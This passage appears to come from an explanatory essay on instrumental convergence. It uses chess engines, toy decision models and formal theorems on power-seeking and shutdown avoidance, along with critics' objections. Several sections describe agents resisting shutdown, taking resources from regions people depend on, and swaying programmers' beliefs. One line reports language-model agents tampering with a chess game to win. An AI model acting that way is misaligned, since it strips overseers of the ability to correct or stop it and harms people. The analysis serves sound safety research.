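In this formula, $s$ is an opening sequence, $p(s)$ is its probability for the network trained on ordinary chess, and $q(s)$ is its probability for the other network. The divergence is 2.59 when stalemate wins and 24.23 when pawns can move sideways, so a typical opening from ordinary chess is about 13 times less probable for the network that can win by stalemate and about 30 billion times less probable for the one whose pawns can move sideways. A factor of 13 is small when there are trillions of plausible openings, and part of it may come from chance differences between training runs, like those seen in the Ruy Lopez.

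The changed goal mattered more at the end of the game. Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion who assessed the games, thought the new rule had little effect on the opening and middlegame but changed the evaluation of certain endgames. Of the games with a winner, 37% ended in stalemate. This figure overstates how much the rule mattered, because AlphaZero often forced stalemate when it could have given checkmate. Still, the pattern resembles that of the paperclip and diamond makers, whose work is much the same early on but differs in the last steps.

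This is only weak evidence for the thesis, because the two goals are so similar. A player strong enough to force stalemate can often force checkmate too. The comparison with sideways pawns does support the explanation that useful means depend heavily on how the world works, at least when the goal changes very little.

A much larger change in the goal can turn a resource into a burden. In losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces and must capture whenever possible. A queen can be especially awkward to have, because the opponent can force it to make one capture after another. The comparison with ordinary chess is imperfect, since compulsory capture also changes which moves are available. Still, keeping material is not useful for every goal in a chess-like game.

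A player with the reverse of the usual goal can also need the usual means. In chess problems called selfmates, White has to force an unwilling Black to checkmate White. Black will do this only when no other legal move is left, so White typically needs many pieces to take the other moves away. Material therefore still helps White control what Black can do. Losing chess also reverses the usual goal, but material is a burden there because the goal is to have none.

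### Pawns and Deep Blue

As far as a human can tell, a modern chess engine plays the move most likely to lead to checkmate. That move usually keeps its pawns safe, because an engine that was careless with them would lose long before it reached a promising position. But when sacrificing a pawn offers a better chance of checkmate, the engine sacrifices it. Yudkowsky uses this example in Arbital to show that an engine can defend its pawns in game after game without valuing them for their own sake.

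Yudkowsky argues that if you could see, without a computer's help, that the engine protected pawns slightly more than winning required, you would know how to improve its play. Modern engines are too strong for an unaided human to do that, so nobody could spot such a bias unaided.

One version of chess that Tomašev and colleagues tested allows players to capture their own pieces. AlphaZero did so in just over half of its games. In 87% of these captures it took a pawn, often to open a line for an attack or to clear an escape route for its king. In about 1% it took its own queen, mostly when it was already winning. Its training gave it no reason to win quickly, so it could give up even its most powerful piece once the win was secure.

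Knowing that pawns are only a means lets you predict that a strong engine will usually keep them, but not when it will give one up. Yudkowsky calls this kind of ignorance Vingean uncertainty, after the writer Vernor Vinge. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have foreseen its moves unaided. But they knew that it would steer towards positions in which it won, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as a chess program gets stronger, we become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move.

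We can confidently predict that a highly skilled player will win only when its opponent is less skilled. Tomašev and colleagues found that when AlphaZero played ordinary chess against itself with a minute for each move, White scored 50.8% of the points. Longer thinking time also led to more draws in every version of the game they tested.

Strong engines can become more alike and also harder for humans to predict, because they are growing similar to each other rather than to human players. In Laskos's test, Leela's move matched Stockfish's more than half the time, and a human without an engine would presumably predict Stockfish less well. When humans can solve a problem themselves, they can predict that a strong engine will find the same answer.

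Yudkowsky places instrumental convergence between these extremes. We may be unable to predict a chess engine's next move but still expect it to keep its pieces active. He suggests that, similarly, if a superintelligent agent in the real world had to decide at the outset whether it would ever gather more resources, we could make a good guess at its decision without knowing how it would gather them.

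### Why chess programs stay on the board

Chess programs also provide an obvious objection to the thesis. A program has the goal of winning and searches for moves that achieve it, which seems to be all that instrumental convergence requires. Yet ordinary chess engines don't resist being switched off, seize more computing power or drug their opponents, even though programs have played better than any human for many years.

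Convergence depends on which policies are open to an agent, and chess engines can choose only among legal moves. AlphaZero's network assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible ways of moving a piece, and none of them would stop someone from unplugging it. Its search also couldn't identify a reason to stop them, because it covers only chess positions, which don't include the plug. Within the game, AlphaZero does have convergent instrumental goals, such as keeping material, mobility and a safe king.

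Omohundro's chess robot differs from an ordinary chess engine because it can act outside the game and knows that it can be unplugged. A goal of winning does not by itself make a system resist being switched off.

The reply explains why ordinary engines are harmless, but it gives only limited reassurance about other systems. A program that only has to play chess can be restricted to legal moves without making it less useful. A program meant to write software or manage a business needs a far wider range of actions, and its designers cannot easily list the harmless ones in advance. In 2025, researchers reported that language-model agents told to win at chess and able to run commands on a computer sometimes tampered with the game.

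## Does convergence grow stronger as an agent gets better at optimising?

Yudkowsky's claim in Arbital that convergence "becomes truer" with skill is about agents with different goals. Comparing weak chess engines with strong ones would only show how skill affects agents with the same goal. Whether the claim is true depends on how the agents get better at optimising.

### Nine outcomes against one

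This example uses invented numbers for illustration. An agent must choose between action A, which leads to a later choice among $k$ outcomes, and action B, which leads to one other outcome. A is like saving your money, and B is like spending it all today on one thing. The agent's goal gives each outcome a utility, drawn independently from between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely.

A weak agent doesn't see everything that A makes possible. Suppose it notices only $m$ of the $k$ outcomes and ignores the rest. It picks A if the best outcome it has noticed there beats the one that B leads to. It is comparing $m+1$ outcomes, each equally likely to be the best, and only one of them lies behind B. The probability that it picks A is therefore

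$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

Two agents with unrelated goals make the same first move if both pick A or both pick B. The table shows what happens when $k$ is 9 and each agent notices its own random selection of the nine outcomes.

| Outcomes noticed | Probability of picking A | Two agents make the same first move | Two agents reach the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
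| 9 | 90% | 82% | 10% |

Agents with more foresight are more likely to agree on the first step but less likely to end at the same outcome. An agent with full foresight is equally likely to favour any of the ten outcomes, so two such agents have a 10% chance of wanting the same one. Short-sighted agents end at the same outcome more often because half of them choose B, which leads to only one outcome.

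These figures would be the same for any other continuous distribution of utilities, provided that it was the same for all ten outcomes. But if B usually led to something much better than the outcomes behind A, far fewer agents would pick A.

An agent also doesn't need detailed foresight if it understands the value of being able to choose later. Suppose it cannot name any of the nine outcomes but knows it will be able to compare them once it gets there. The best of nine random utilities is 0.9 on average, so the agent picks A whenever B is worth less than 0.9, which is again 90% of the time.

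### What happens when A has a cost

So far A has been free, and real means rarely are. Saving money means going without things, and a mine takes years to dig. Suppose that picking A costs the agent $c$ units of utility. If the best outcome behind A is worth $x$, the agent now picks A only when B is worth less than $x - c$. For an agent with full foresight, averaging over the possible values of $x$ gives

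$$\int_c^1 (x-c)\,k x^{k-1}\,dx = \frac{k}{k+1} - c + \frac{c^{k+1}}{k+1}$$

With three outcomes and a penalty of 0.2, the probability of picking A falls from 75% to about 55%. With a penalty of 0.5, it falls to 27%, and B becomes the more likely first move.

Agents with more foresight still choose A more often, but in this case they are less likely to make the same choice as each other. At a cost of 0.2, an agent that notices only one of the three outcomes picks A 32% of the time, compared with 55% for an agent that notices all three. Two agents that each notice one outcome make the same first move 56% of the time, mostly because both reject A. For two agents that notice all three, the figure is only slightly more than 50%.

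A more skilled agent also notices the cost. An agent that understood all three outcomes but overlooked the cost would pick A 75% of the time, and learning about the cost would lower that to 55%. So learning more makes an agent more likely to choose a common means only if what it learns mostly favours that means. That seems more likely for something with as many uses as energy than for a tool with three uses.

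### Which abilities an agent needs first

Even the weakest agent in the example predicts where its actions would lead and chooses between them on that basis. PlaNet, an agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, does this with three learned components. One estimates the current state of the world, a second predicts how an action would change it, and a third predicts the reward in each state. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and shifts its plans towards the sequences with the highest predicted reward.

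Ngo and colleagues point out that better predictions of the world don't correct a mistaken reward component. Better predictions may make its effects worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently. A single neural network without separate components might also learn to plan, and Ngo and colleagues treat how much existing networks do this as an open question.

Chess programs plan within a single domain, and they don't interfere with their off switches. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that designers need to worry about such interference only once an AI system can plan by consequences across many domains and understands its own situation. According to Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, a system with that understanding knows that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that programmers surround it, and that the wider world can affect its goals.

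Each piece of knowledge gives the agent new reasons to act. Once it knows that someone can shut the computer down, it has the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to prevent that. If it also knows that the programmers' decision to shut it down depends on what they believe, it has a reason to influence their beliefs. It might gain this knowledge because its programmers teach it, because it learns well in general, or because it improves itself enough to learn well in general.

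Around 2016, Yudkowsky thought that existing programs were nowhere near having these abilities. That judgement is out of date, at least for self-knowledge. Ngo and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-4 hard questions about its own architecture and training, and it answered 85% correctly without being shown examples. Answering such questions is much easier than using the answers to choose actions, and Ngo and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that would use them that way without being prompted.

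An agent's skill at optimising doesn't by itself determine which means it will pursue. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* separates what an AI system needs in order to plan from the motives it would need to seek power, and both from the incentives its circumstances create. A system could be an excellent planner and have a goal that gives it no use for A.

The example also shows how trial and error can replace foresight. Suppose a learner faces the choice between A and B thousands of times with the same utilities, and keeps a running average of the reward that follows each action. At first it picks at random among the outcomes A leads to, so neither action has an advantage on average. As it learns which of these outcomes has the highest utility, its average for A rises towards that utility. By the end it prefers A whenever a perfect planner would, even though it doesn't represent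 the fact that A keeps its options open.

The learner must try A often enough to find the good outcomes. If it gives up after a few disappointing rewards, it may prefer B forever. It also learns only from situations it has met, so its training may not have taught it what to do when it first gets a chance to avoid being switched off. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) assumes that training has given the learner some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and proves from this that the learner is likely to avoid shutdown in the new situation. The proof therefore doesn't cover a learner that has picked up only habits.

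### Does the agent have to choose well?

Most of the agents above choose the best option they notice, but real agents make errors, settle for less or follow a rule of thumb. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) investigates how much of the argument still holds for such agents. It extends an earlier theorem about optimal policies, which applies only to agents that choose perfectly.

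Their simplest case comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose his utility function assigns 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in some order. Death ranks highest in two of the six possible orders. In either of those two, swapping the utility of death with that of the cherry or the apple makes a fruit rank highest instead. A player who always picks the best outcome therefore goes right for four of the six utility functions.

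Turner and Tadepalli generalise this with the notion of a retargetable decision rule. A decision rule takes in a parameter $\theta$, such as a utility function, and returns the probability that the agent brings about each outcome. Rearranging $\theta$ means giving the same numbers to different outcomes. Let $S$ be a small set of outcomes, such as death, and $L$ a larger set, such as the two fruits. The rule is retargetable from $S$ to $L$ if there is a way of rearranging that turns every $\theta$ favouring $S$ into one favouring $L$. It is retargetable $n$ times over if $n$ such rearrangements exist and no two of them ever produce the same result. The theorem compares how many rearrangements $\theta'$ of any given $\theta$ favour each set:

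$$\#\{\theta' : p(L \mid \theta') > p(S \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : p(L \mid \theta') < p(S \mid \theta')\}$$

The proof is by counting. Every arrangement that favours $S$ has $n$ partners that favour $L$, and no two arrangements share a partner. Leaving ties aside, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the arrangements therefore favour $L$, the same fraction as in the example with actions A and B.

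This argument does not require the agent to pick the best outcome. The table shows, for each of five rules applied to Pac-Man, how many of the six utility functions make fruit more likely than death.

| How the player chooses | Fruit more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Usually the best, with occasional errors | 4 | 0 | 2 |
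| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The player who always picks the outcome his utility function ranks lowest still survives for four utility functions out of six, because two of the three outcomes require him to stay alive. The theorem also covers an agent that draws a few plans at random and takes the best of them, and one that picks at random from some top fraction of its plans. It doesn't cover a player who heads for the ghost whatever his utility function is, because rearranging the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change what he does.

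So an agent need not be optimal for the tendency to appear. But this result also undermines a simple version of Yudkowsky's claim, because in some cases getting better at ranking outcomes doesn't strengthen the tendency. A player who picks an outcome at random survives two thirds of the time, and a perfect chooser survives for two thirds of utility functions. An agent that picked one of the ten outcomes behind A and B at random would start with A 90% of the time, just like an agent with full foresight.

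The random player still needs skill, because he picks a destination at random and then reliably reaches it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with driving to a random place, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. A clumsy agent is more like the second driver and will seldom reach an outcome that takes a long series of correct steps. The part of optimisation power that strengthens convergence here is the ability to find and reach distant outcomes.

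### Leaving the first room

*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer collects treasure in a temple full of traps, shows the difference between short and long foresight. The explorer starts on a platform above a ladder and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If an agent cares only about the immediate reward for its first action, it will not go down the ladder under most reward functions, because going down is only one of the five actions.

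Now suppose that every action except going down would kill the explorer. An agent that cares about what happens later will go down for most reward functions, since death would cut it off from almost everything it might want. The two agents converge on opposite moves, so greater foresight has changed what they converge on rather than just strengthening an existing preference.

Turner and Tadepalli then consider agents that value whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. The explorer can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying there, because leaving gives access to other rooms, scores and collections of items. So for most ways of valuing the screens, the best policy is to leave the room.

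A learning algorithm has to discover this for itself. Suppose the reward depends on which items the explorer is carrying at the end. DQN, an influential learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to leave the first room, so it never encounters the rewards for items elsewhere and stays there however large they are. An algorithm that has explored three more rooms can find a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more, swapping the values of the key and the sword will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed to explore such games thoroughly, to be even more retargetable.

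They suggest that the pattern is general, because a useful training method has to work for many tasks. As methods improve, a change of reward should therefore redirect the trained agent towards more kinds of outcome. For example, even a poor method can train an agent to stay where it starts, but only a method that can find the whole route can train it to reach the end of the game. Improvement therefore mostly adds outcomes that take many steps to reach, where survival and resources matter. In 2022 they argued that reinforcement learners failed to resist shutdown because these systems couldn't learn such long sequences of actions, and that the systems' goals were no reason for reassurance.

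Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that this link between better methods and greater retargetability is speculation. They prove that retargetability leads to the tendency, but not that more capable methods must be retargetable over dangerous outcomes. A method might be easy to redirect between ways of cleaning a room but hard to redirect towards anything outside the room. They also note that reward changes a network's behaviour in training but doesn't necessarily become the network's goal.

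The count is also not a forecast, because it gives every rearrangement of a reward function the same weight, and developers don't choose goals at random. And the fact that a means is useful for a goal doesn't show that an agent will pursue it. Thorstad (2026) makes this argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* against the earlier theorem that this one builds on.

### Do more capable language models become more alike?

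Language models provide a lot of data on how skill relates to similarity, because many developers have built them and they can be compared on thousands of test questions. Accurate models are bound to agree often because they share the right answers, so a useful measure of similarity has to subtract this agreement.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure they call CAPA:

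$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, calculated from the probability each gives to every option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two equally accurate models would agree if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each right on 80% of ten-option questions would agree on about 64.4% of them by chance. If they agree on 72%, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.21. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

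They applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group, leaving out pairs from the same developer. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Hard questions did not seem to explain this trend. The trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions.

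*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if errors were random. The paper's regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. The pattern also held for 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 20 models that rated job applicants.

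The two studies overlap, since both use the Hugging Face leaderboard, and their models date from early 2025 or before. Models from different developers also aren't necessarily independent. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

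These results complicate the idea that skill removes quirks. In the simple model of two chess engines, errors were random. The language models' errors overlap more than random errors would, and the overlap grows as the models improve. Good reasoners may agree because they reach the same correct answer, but that cannot explain why they share wrong ones. Models that learn from much the same text may pick up the same misconceptions, though neither study establishes the cause.

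Every model had the same task, either choosing the correct option or rating an applicant by the same criteria, so the results are about skill, not goals. A test of instrumental convergence would have to give models different goals and check whether their means become more alike as the models improve. Even then, the common errors suggest being careful about why the means are alike. If two AI agents with different goals both started to acquire resources, they might have worked out independently that resources are useful, or they might have learned the same habit from the same text.

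### Agreement in outline and in detail

The stronger agents in the first example agree on action A because it can lead to so many different outcomes. They agree less on more specific choices. Suppose the nine outcomes A can lead to are split evenly among three sites. Two agents with full foresight and unrelated goals make the same first move 82% of the time. They pick the same site, or both pick B, only 28% of the time, and they reach the same outcome 10% of the time.

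This contrast depends partly on assuming that the outcomes' utilities are unrelated. Sometimes several means produce the same outcome and differ only in the resources they use. For example, the paperclip maker and the diamond maker both benefit from the less wasteful of two power cables, and the better they are at comparing cables, the more likely they are to choose it. So when both agents have reason to do something, skill can lead them to agree in detail on how to do it.

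Skill can also lead an agent away from a common means. Suppose an agent can either buy a general-purpose set of tools worth 0.8 to any goal, or follow a specialised plan whose value to its own goal is a random number between 0 and 1. If it notices no specialised plans, it buys the tools. If it notices one, it buys the tools 80% of the time, because the plan is worth more than 0.8 only one time in five. With three plans the figure is 51%, and with nine it is 13%. As agents with unrelated goals become more skilled, they notice more plans, so more of them pass up the tools for a plan suited to their own goal.

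Greater foresight strengthens convergence in the invented example with actions A and B, because everything the agent newly notices requires the common means. It weakens convergence in the invented example with the tools, where everything the agent newly notices avoids the common means. The exceptions that Yudkowsky allows in Arbital, such as the sacrificed pawn, are like the tools example, and an agent that is better at searching is more likely to find them.

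Whether convergence grows stronger as agents improve depends partly on how broad the class of actions is. Almost any specialised plan for making something uses energy, so a more inventive agent will usually find more uses for energy and few ways to do without it. It can much more easily replace a standard wire-bending machine. As the paperclip maker and the diamond maker improve, they may both build more power stations, while the machines those stations power become less alike.

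## Can convergence be proved for most goals?

Invented examples can show how convergence might come about, but showing that it holds for most goals takes a proof. Benson-Tilsen and Soares published one of the earliest attempts in 2016. They were responding to some of Omohundro's critics, who had argued that a powerful machine with no interest in people would leave them alone because resources are plentiful.

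### A universe divided into regions

Their model universe has a finite number of regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step the agent acts in all of them. Some actions need resources, which the agent can move in from other regions, and some produce new ones. A resource is anything that gives the agent more actions to choose from, so machines and techniques count as well as energy. The agent's utility is a sum over the regions, and depends on the state $s_i$ that each region is in at the end:

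$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The regions affect each other only through the resources that the agent moves between them.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so that $U_i$ is the same number whatever state that region is in. Anything the agent does there is then purely a means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that gives back all the resources it uses in a region and produces some extra. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy that went into them. (Their formal definition is stricter. Every step has to give back what it used, so the panels qualify only if a single step is long enough to include the payback.)

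Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without taking resources from this one. If a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a strategy elsewhere worth more than $u$, then every optimal strategy takes resources from this region. This follows because an agent that takes nothing gets at most $u$ from the other regions, and it loses nothing by taking this region's resources, since it doesn't care about the region's state.

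The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the region whose resources it could take. Suppose the agent can get 100 units of utility from the other regions without those resources, and 130 with them. If the best and worst states of this region differ by only 20 units, the agent will still take the resources, because it gains 30 and loses at most 20. If the states differ by 40, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may or may not leave the region alone.

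The worked example is a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of $m$ cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is found by multiplying the number of 1s in each region at the end by that region's weight, then adding the results.

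A small example has two regions of four cells each. The agent is indifferent to one region, which has a weight of zero. The other has a positive weight and starts with four 0s. If the agent uses only the region it cares about, it must burn one 0 for every 0 it changes to a 1, so it ends with two 1s. If it burns the four cells of the zero-weight region, it ends with four 1s. In general, if the other regions start with at least $m$ 0s between them, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in the zero-weight region, or all but one.

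Giving that region a positive weight doesn't protect it either, because the agent then turns the region's cells into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. If people lived there and wanted a pattern with several 0s, they wouldn't get it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply this to the Earth. A square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it hold, on average, roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy. They argue that anyone who expects an indifferent machine to ignore us must show that collecting this energy would use more energy than it yields. Pointing to the greater supply in space isn't enough, because the agent could collect both. This argument is easier to make in the model than in the real world, because the model's agent acts in every region at every step and so never has to put one off for another.

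They acknowledge other simplifications. The agent always finds the best strategy, however hard it is to find. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's survival only crudely, and can represent rival agents only if the agent can already predict their responses.

In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad objects that the theorem is about trade-offs between values and adds little to what we already knew, which is that an agent gives up what it values less to get what it values more. Whether people are safe depends on how much the agent values them, and the theorem takes that as given. This is a fair description, but the theorem does counter the view, held by the critics Benson-Tilsen and Soares had in mind, that indifference is enough to keep people safe. It applies to every goal that is indifferent or nearly indifferent to a region, but it doesn't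 establish how many goals are like that.

### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) count goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process is like a one-player board game whose squares are states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives each time it visits that state.

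The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value. A higher discount rate means a more patient agent, despite what the name suggests.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the total discounted reward that an agent with reward function $R$ collects if it starts in state $s$ and follows the best policy. The power of $s$ is

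$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_R$ is over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward for starting in $s$, whatever it does next. The discounts on all later steps add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by the inverse, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, turns the total into an average reward per step.

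Their main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go into a left room, go into a right room or shut down, which puts it in a single state it can never leave. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, and the agent can't go back to the start. In the right room, it can stay in either inner state indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in the lower inner state but can visit the upper one only on every other step.

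Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A shut-down agent gets the same random reward forever, so the power of shutdown is 0.5. In either inner state on the right, the agent can choose the better of two random rewards and keep it, which averages 0.67. The lower state on the left has a power of 0.59 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, because the agent can get the upper state's reward only half the time, even when that reward is higher.

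### Counting rearranged rewards

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If you were certain that the agent was rewarded only for shutting down, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold for most reward functions, and they define "most" exactly.

Turner and colleagues count rearrangements of the same rewards, as in the Pac-Man example. Eight different rewards can go to the eight states in 40,320 ways. They compare this count to a vote. One option beats another "for most" reward functions if, whatever list of rewards you start with, it wins or ties, meaning that it is favoured by at least half of the arrangements that favour either option. They apply the same test to probability distributions over reward functions.

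They also need to say what it means for one state to offer more options than another. Each policy leads to a pattern of visits, which records how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted. A state $s$ offers at least as many options as $s'$ if the patterns available from $s$ include a copy of all the useful patterns available from $s'$, once you swap the names of some pairs of states. They prove that in this case, at every discount rate,

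$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) \;\ge_{\text{most}}\; \text{POWER}(s',\gamma)$$

So states with more options have more power. From the lower right state, the agent can do everything it could do from the lower left one. It can also move to the upper state and stay there, which is impossible from the lower left.

A companion theorem is about actions. Suppose that action $a$ makes available a copy of all the patterns that action $a'$ does, and that the agent can reach the states in question only by taking one of these two actions now. If $P(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability that $a$ is optimal in state $s$, then at every discount rate

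$$P(s,a,\gamma) \;\ge_{\text{most}}\; P(s,a',\gamma)$$

In this sense, preserving options tends to be optimal, and going right tends to be better than going left.

You can see why by swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms. If both inner states on the left have a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the agent should go left before the swap and right after it. Every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many reward functions favour right as left.

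Some reward functions favour right both before and after the swap. Suppose the upper right state has a reward of 1, the lower left state has 0.8, and the rest have 0. A patient agent goes right and collects 1 at every step. After the swap, the 1 is in the upper left state and the 0.8 is in the lower right. The agent still goes right, because in the left room it would get the 1 only every other step.

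### Avoiding shutdown

Shutdown needs a separate theorem because the agent can shut down immediately, whereas to get into a room it must first pass through an entrance where it can't stay. No pattern of visits inside a room therefore exactly matches shutting down immediately. Thorstad's simplified presentation leaves out this difference. Turner and colleagues' proof that agents tend to avoid shutdown covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, because one step in an entrance doesn't change that average.

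Such an agent shuts down only if the shutdown state's reward is at least as high as that of each of the three other states it could stay in for good. If all the rewards are different, the shutdown state has the highest of those four in a quarter of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues proved only that avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least half of the arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli later raised this lower bound to three quarters, and suggested that in Pac-Man dying immediately is optimal for perhaps one reward function in a million.

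Even when power means being able to get what you want, moving to the state with more power is not always best for most goals. In another small environment, Turner and colleagues show that going north leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and going north-east to one with a power of 0.67, yet north is the best move for only a third of reward functions. Power is an average of how well things can go, so a few very good results can raise it. For most goals in this environment, going to the more powerful state is a detour.

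Keeping options open can also be harmless. An agent that preserves its options will tend not to smash a vase, since it can't put the vase back together. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet understand when seeking power, in their sense, disempowers anyone else.

Thorstad focuses on this gap. An agent that wants to save the whales also seeks power as Turner and colleagues define it, because it too does better with more options. He adds, citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), argues more generally that a theorem with substantial assumptions about goals or the environment can give only limited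 support to a thesis about a wide range of both.

### Agents that have been through training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, DeepMind researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to take account of how training shapes an agent's goals.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" assumes that an agent learns a goal, in the form of a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions that would make the agent's behaviour optimal in every state it visited during training. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both in the set. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and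 ran to the end.

The agent now reaches a state it has never visited, where it can either shut down or carry on. The rewards of unvisited states don't affect whether a goal fits the training data, so a goal that fits will still fit after we rearrange those rewards. This means we can again compare how many of the fitting goals favor each option.

Krakovna and Kramar treat shutdown less generously than Turner and colleagues do. It pays its reward once and then nothing. A state to which the agent can keep returning pays again and again. At a discount rate of 0.9, a state that the agent enters at once and never leaves is worth ten times what shutdown would be worth with the same reward. If shutting down is nevertheless the best choice, the shutdown state must have a much higher reward. Swap the two rewards, and carrying on becomes best. If there are $n$ states to which a sufficiently patient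 agent can keep returning, each one supplies a different swap, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the goals in the set. With nine such states, that is 90%.

The theorem relies on several assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list themselves. Rewards can't be negative, because if every step brought a small penalty, shutting down would end the losses, while returning to the same state would keep adding to them. The agent must also be unable to get back to any state it knows from training. Few real situations are so unfamiliar, and where some states are familiar, training limits the rewards that goals can assign to them. Shutdown must also be new to the agent, so if developers have already trained a system to shut down on request in the same way, the theorem doesn't cover it.

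The most contentious assumption is that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the set. Without this assumption, counting goals doesn't give a probability. Krakovna and Kramar call it a simplification and ask for further work on it.

### Dreamland

Thorstad objects to counting states at all. He replaces the shutdown state in the two-room environment with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other, but it can never leave. It can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

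If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Entering Dreamland then tends to be optimal, by the theorem about preserving options. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rooms have three places to settle, an agent that maximises its average reward would enter Dreamland under roughly 97% of the arrangements.

Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorem's defender with two bad choices. The defender can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we could remove the danger just by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would realise the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but he points out that it gives up the counting argument. If an agent would treat a hundred harmless states like one shutdown state, we can infer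 little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

The claim that most agents would go to Dreamland would be hard to defend. A paperclip maximiser has no use for Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has, because none of them contains a paperclip. The same is true of agents with almost any other goal that concerns the outside world, because Dreamland doesn't contain what they want either.

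The other answer is more promising than Thorstad allows. We can count only the differences that goals are likely to be about, instead of counting raw states. Dreamland then counts as one outcome, just as shutdown did, and goals about the outside world again favour staying out of Dreamland. But the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no assumptions about what agents want, and this repair requires a judgement about which differences matter to the goals an AI system might have. Yudkowsky made the same kind of judgement informally when he argued that most goals can use more energy.

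### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad's other main objection is that we can't infer what an agent is likely to do from what it would do if its reward function were rearranged. Suppose he can help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If these values were swapped, he would rob her. But he doesn't act on swapped values, and he doesn't think it is just luck that he lacks them. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but having more crimes available wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one.

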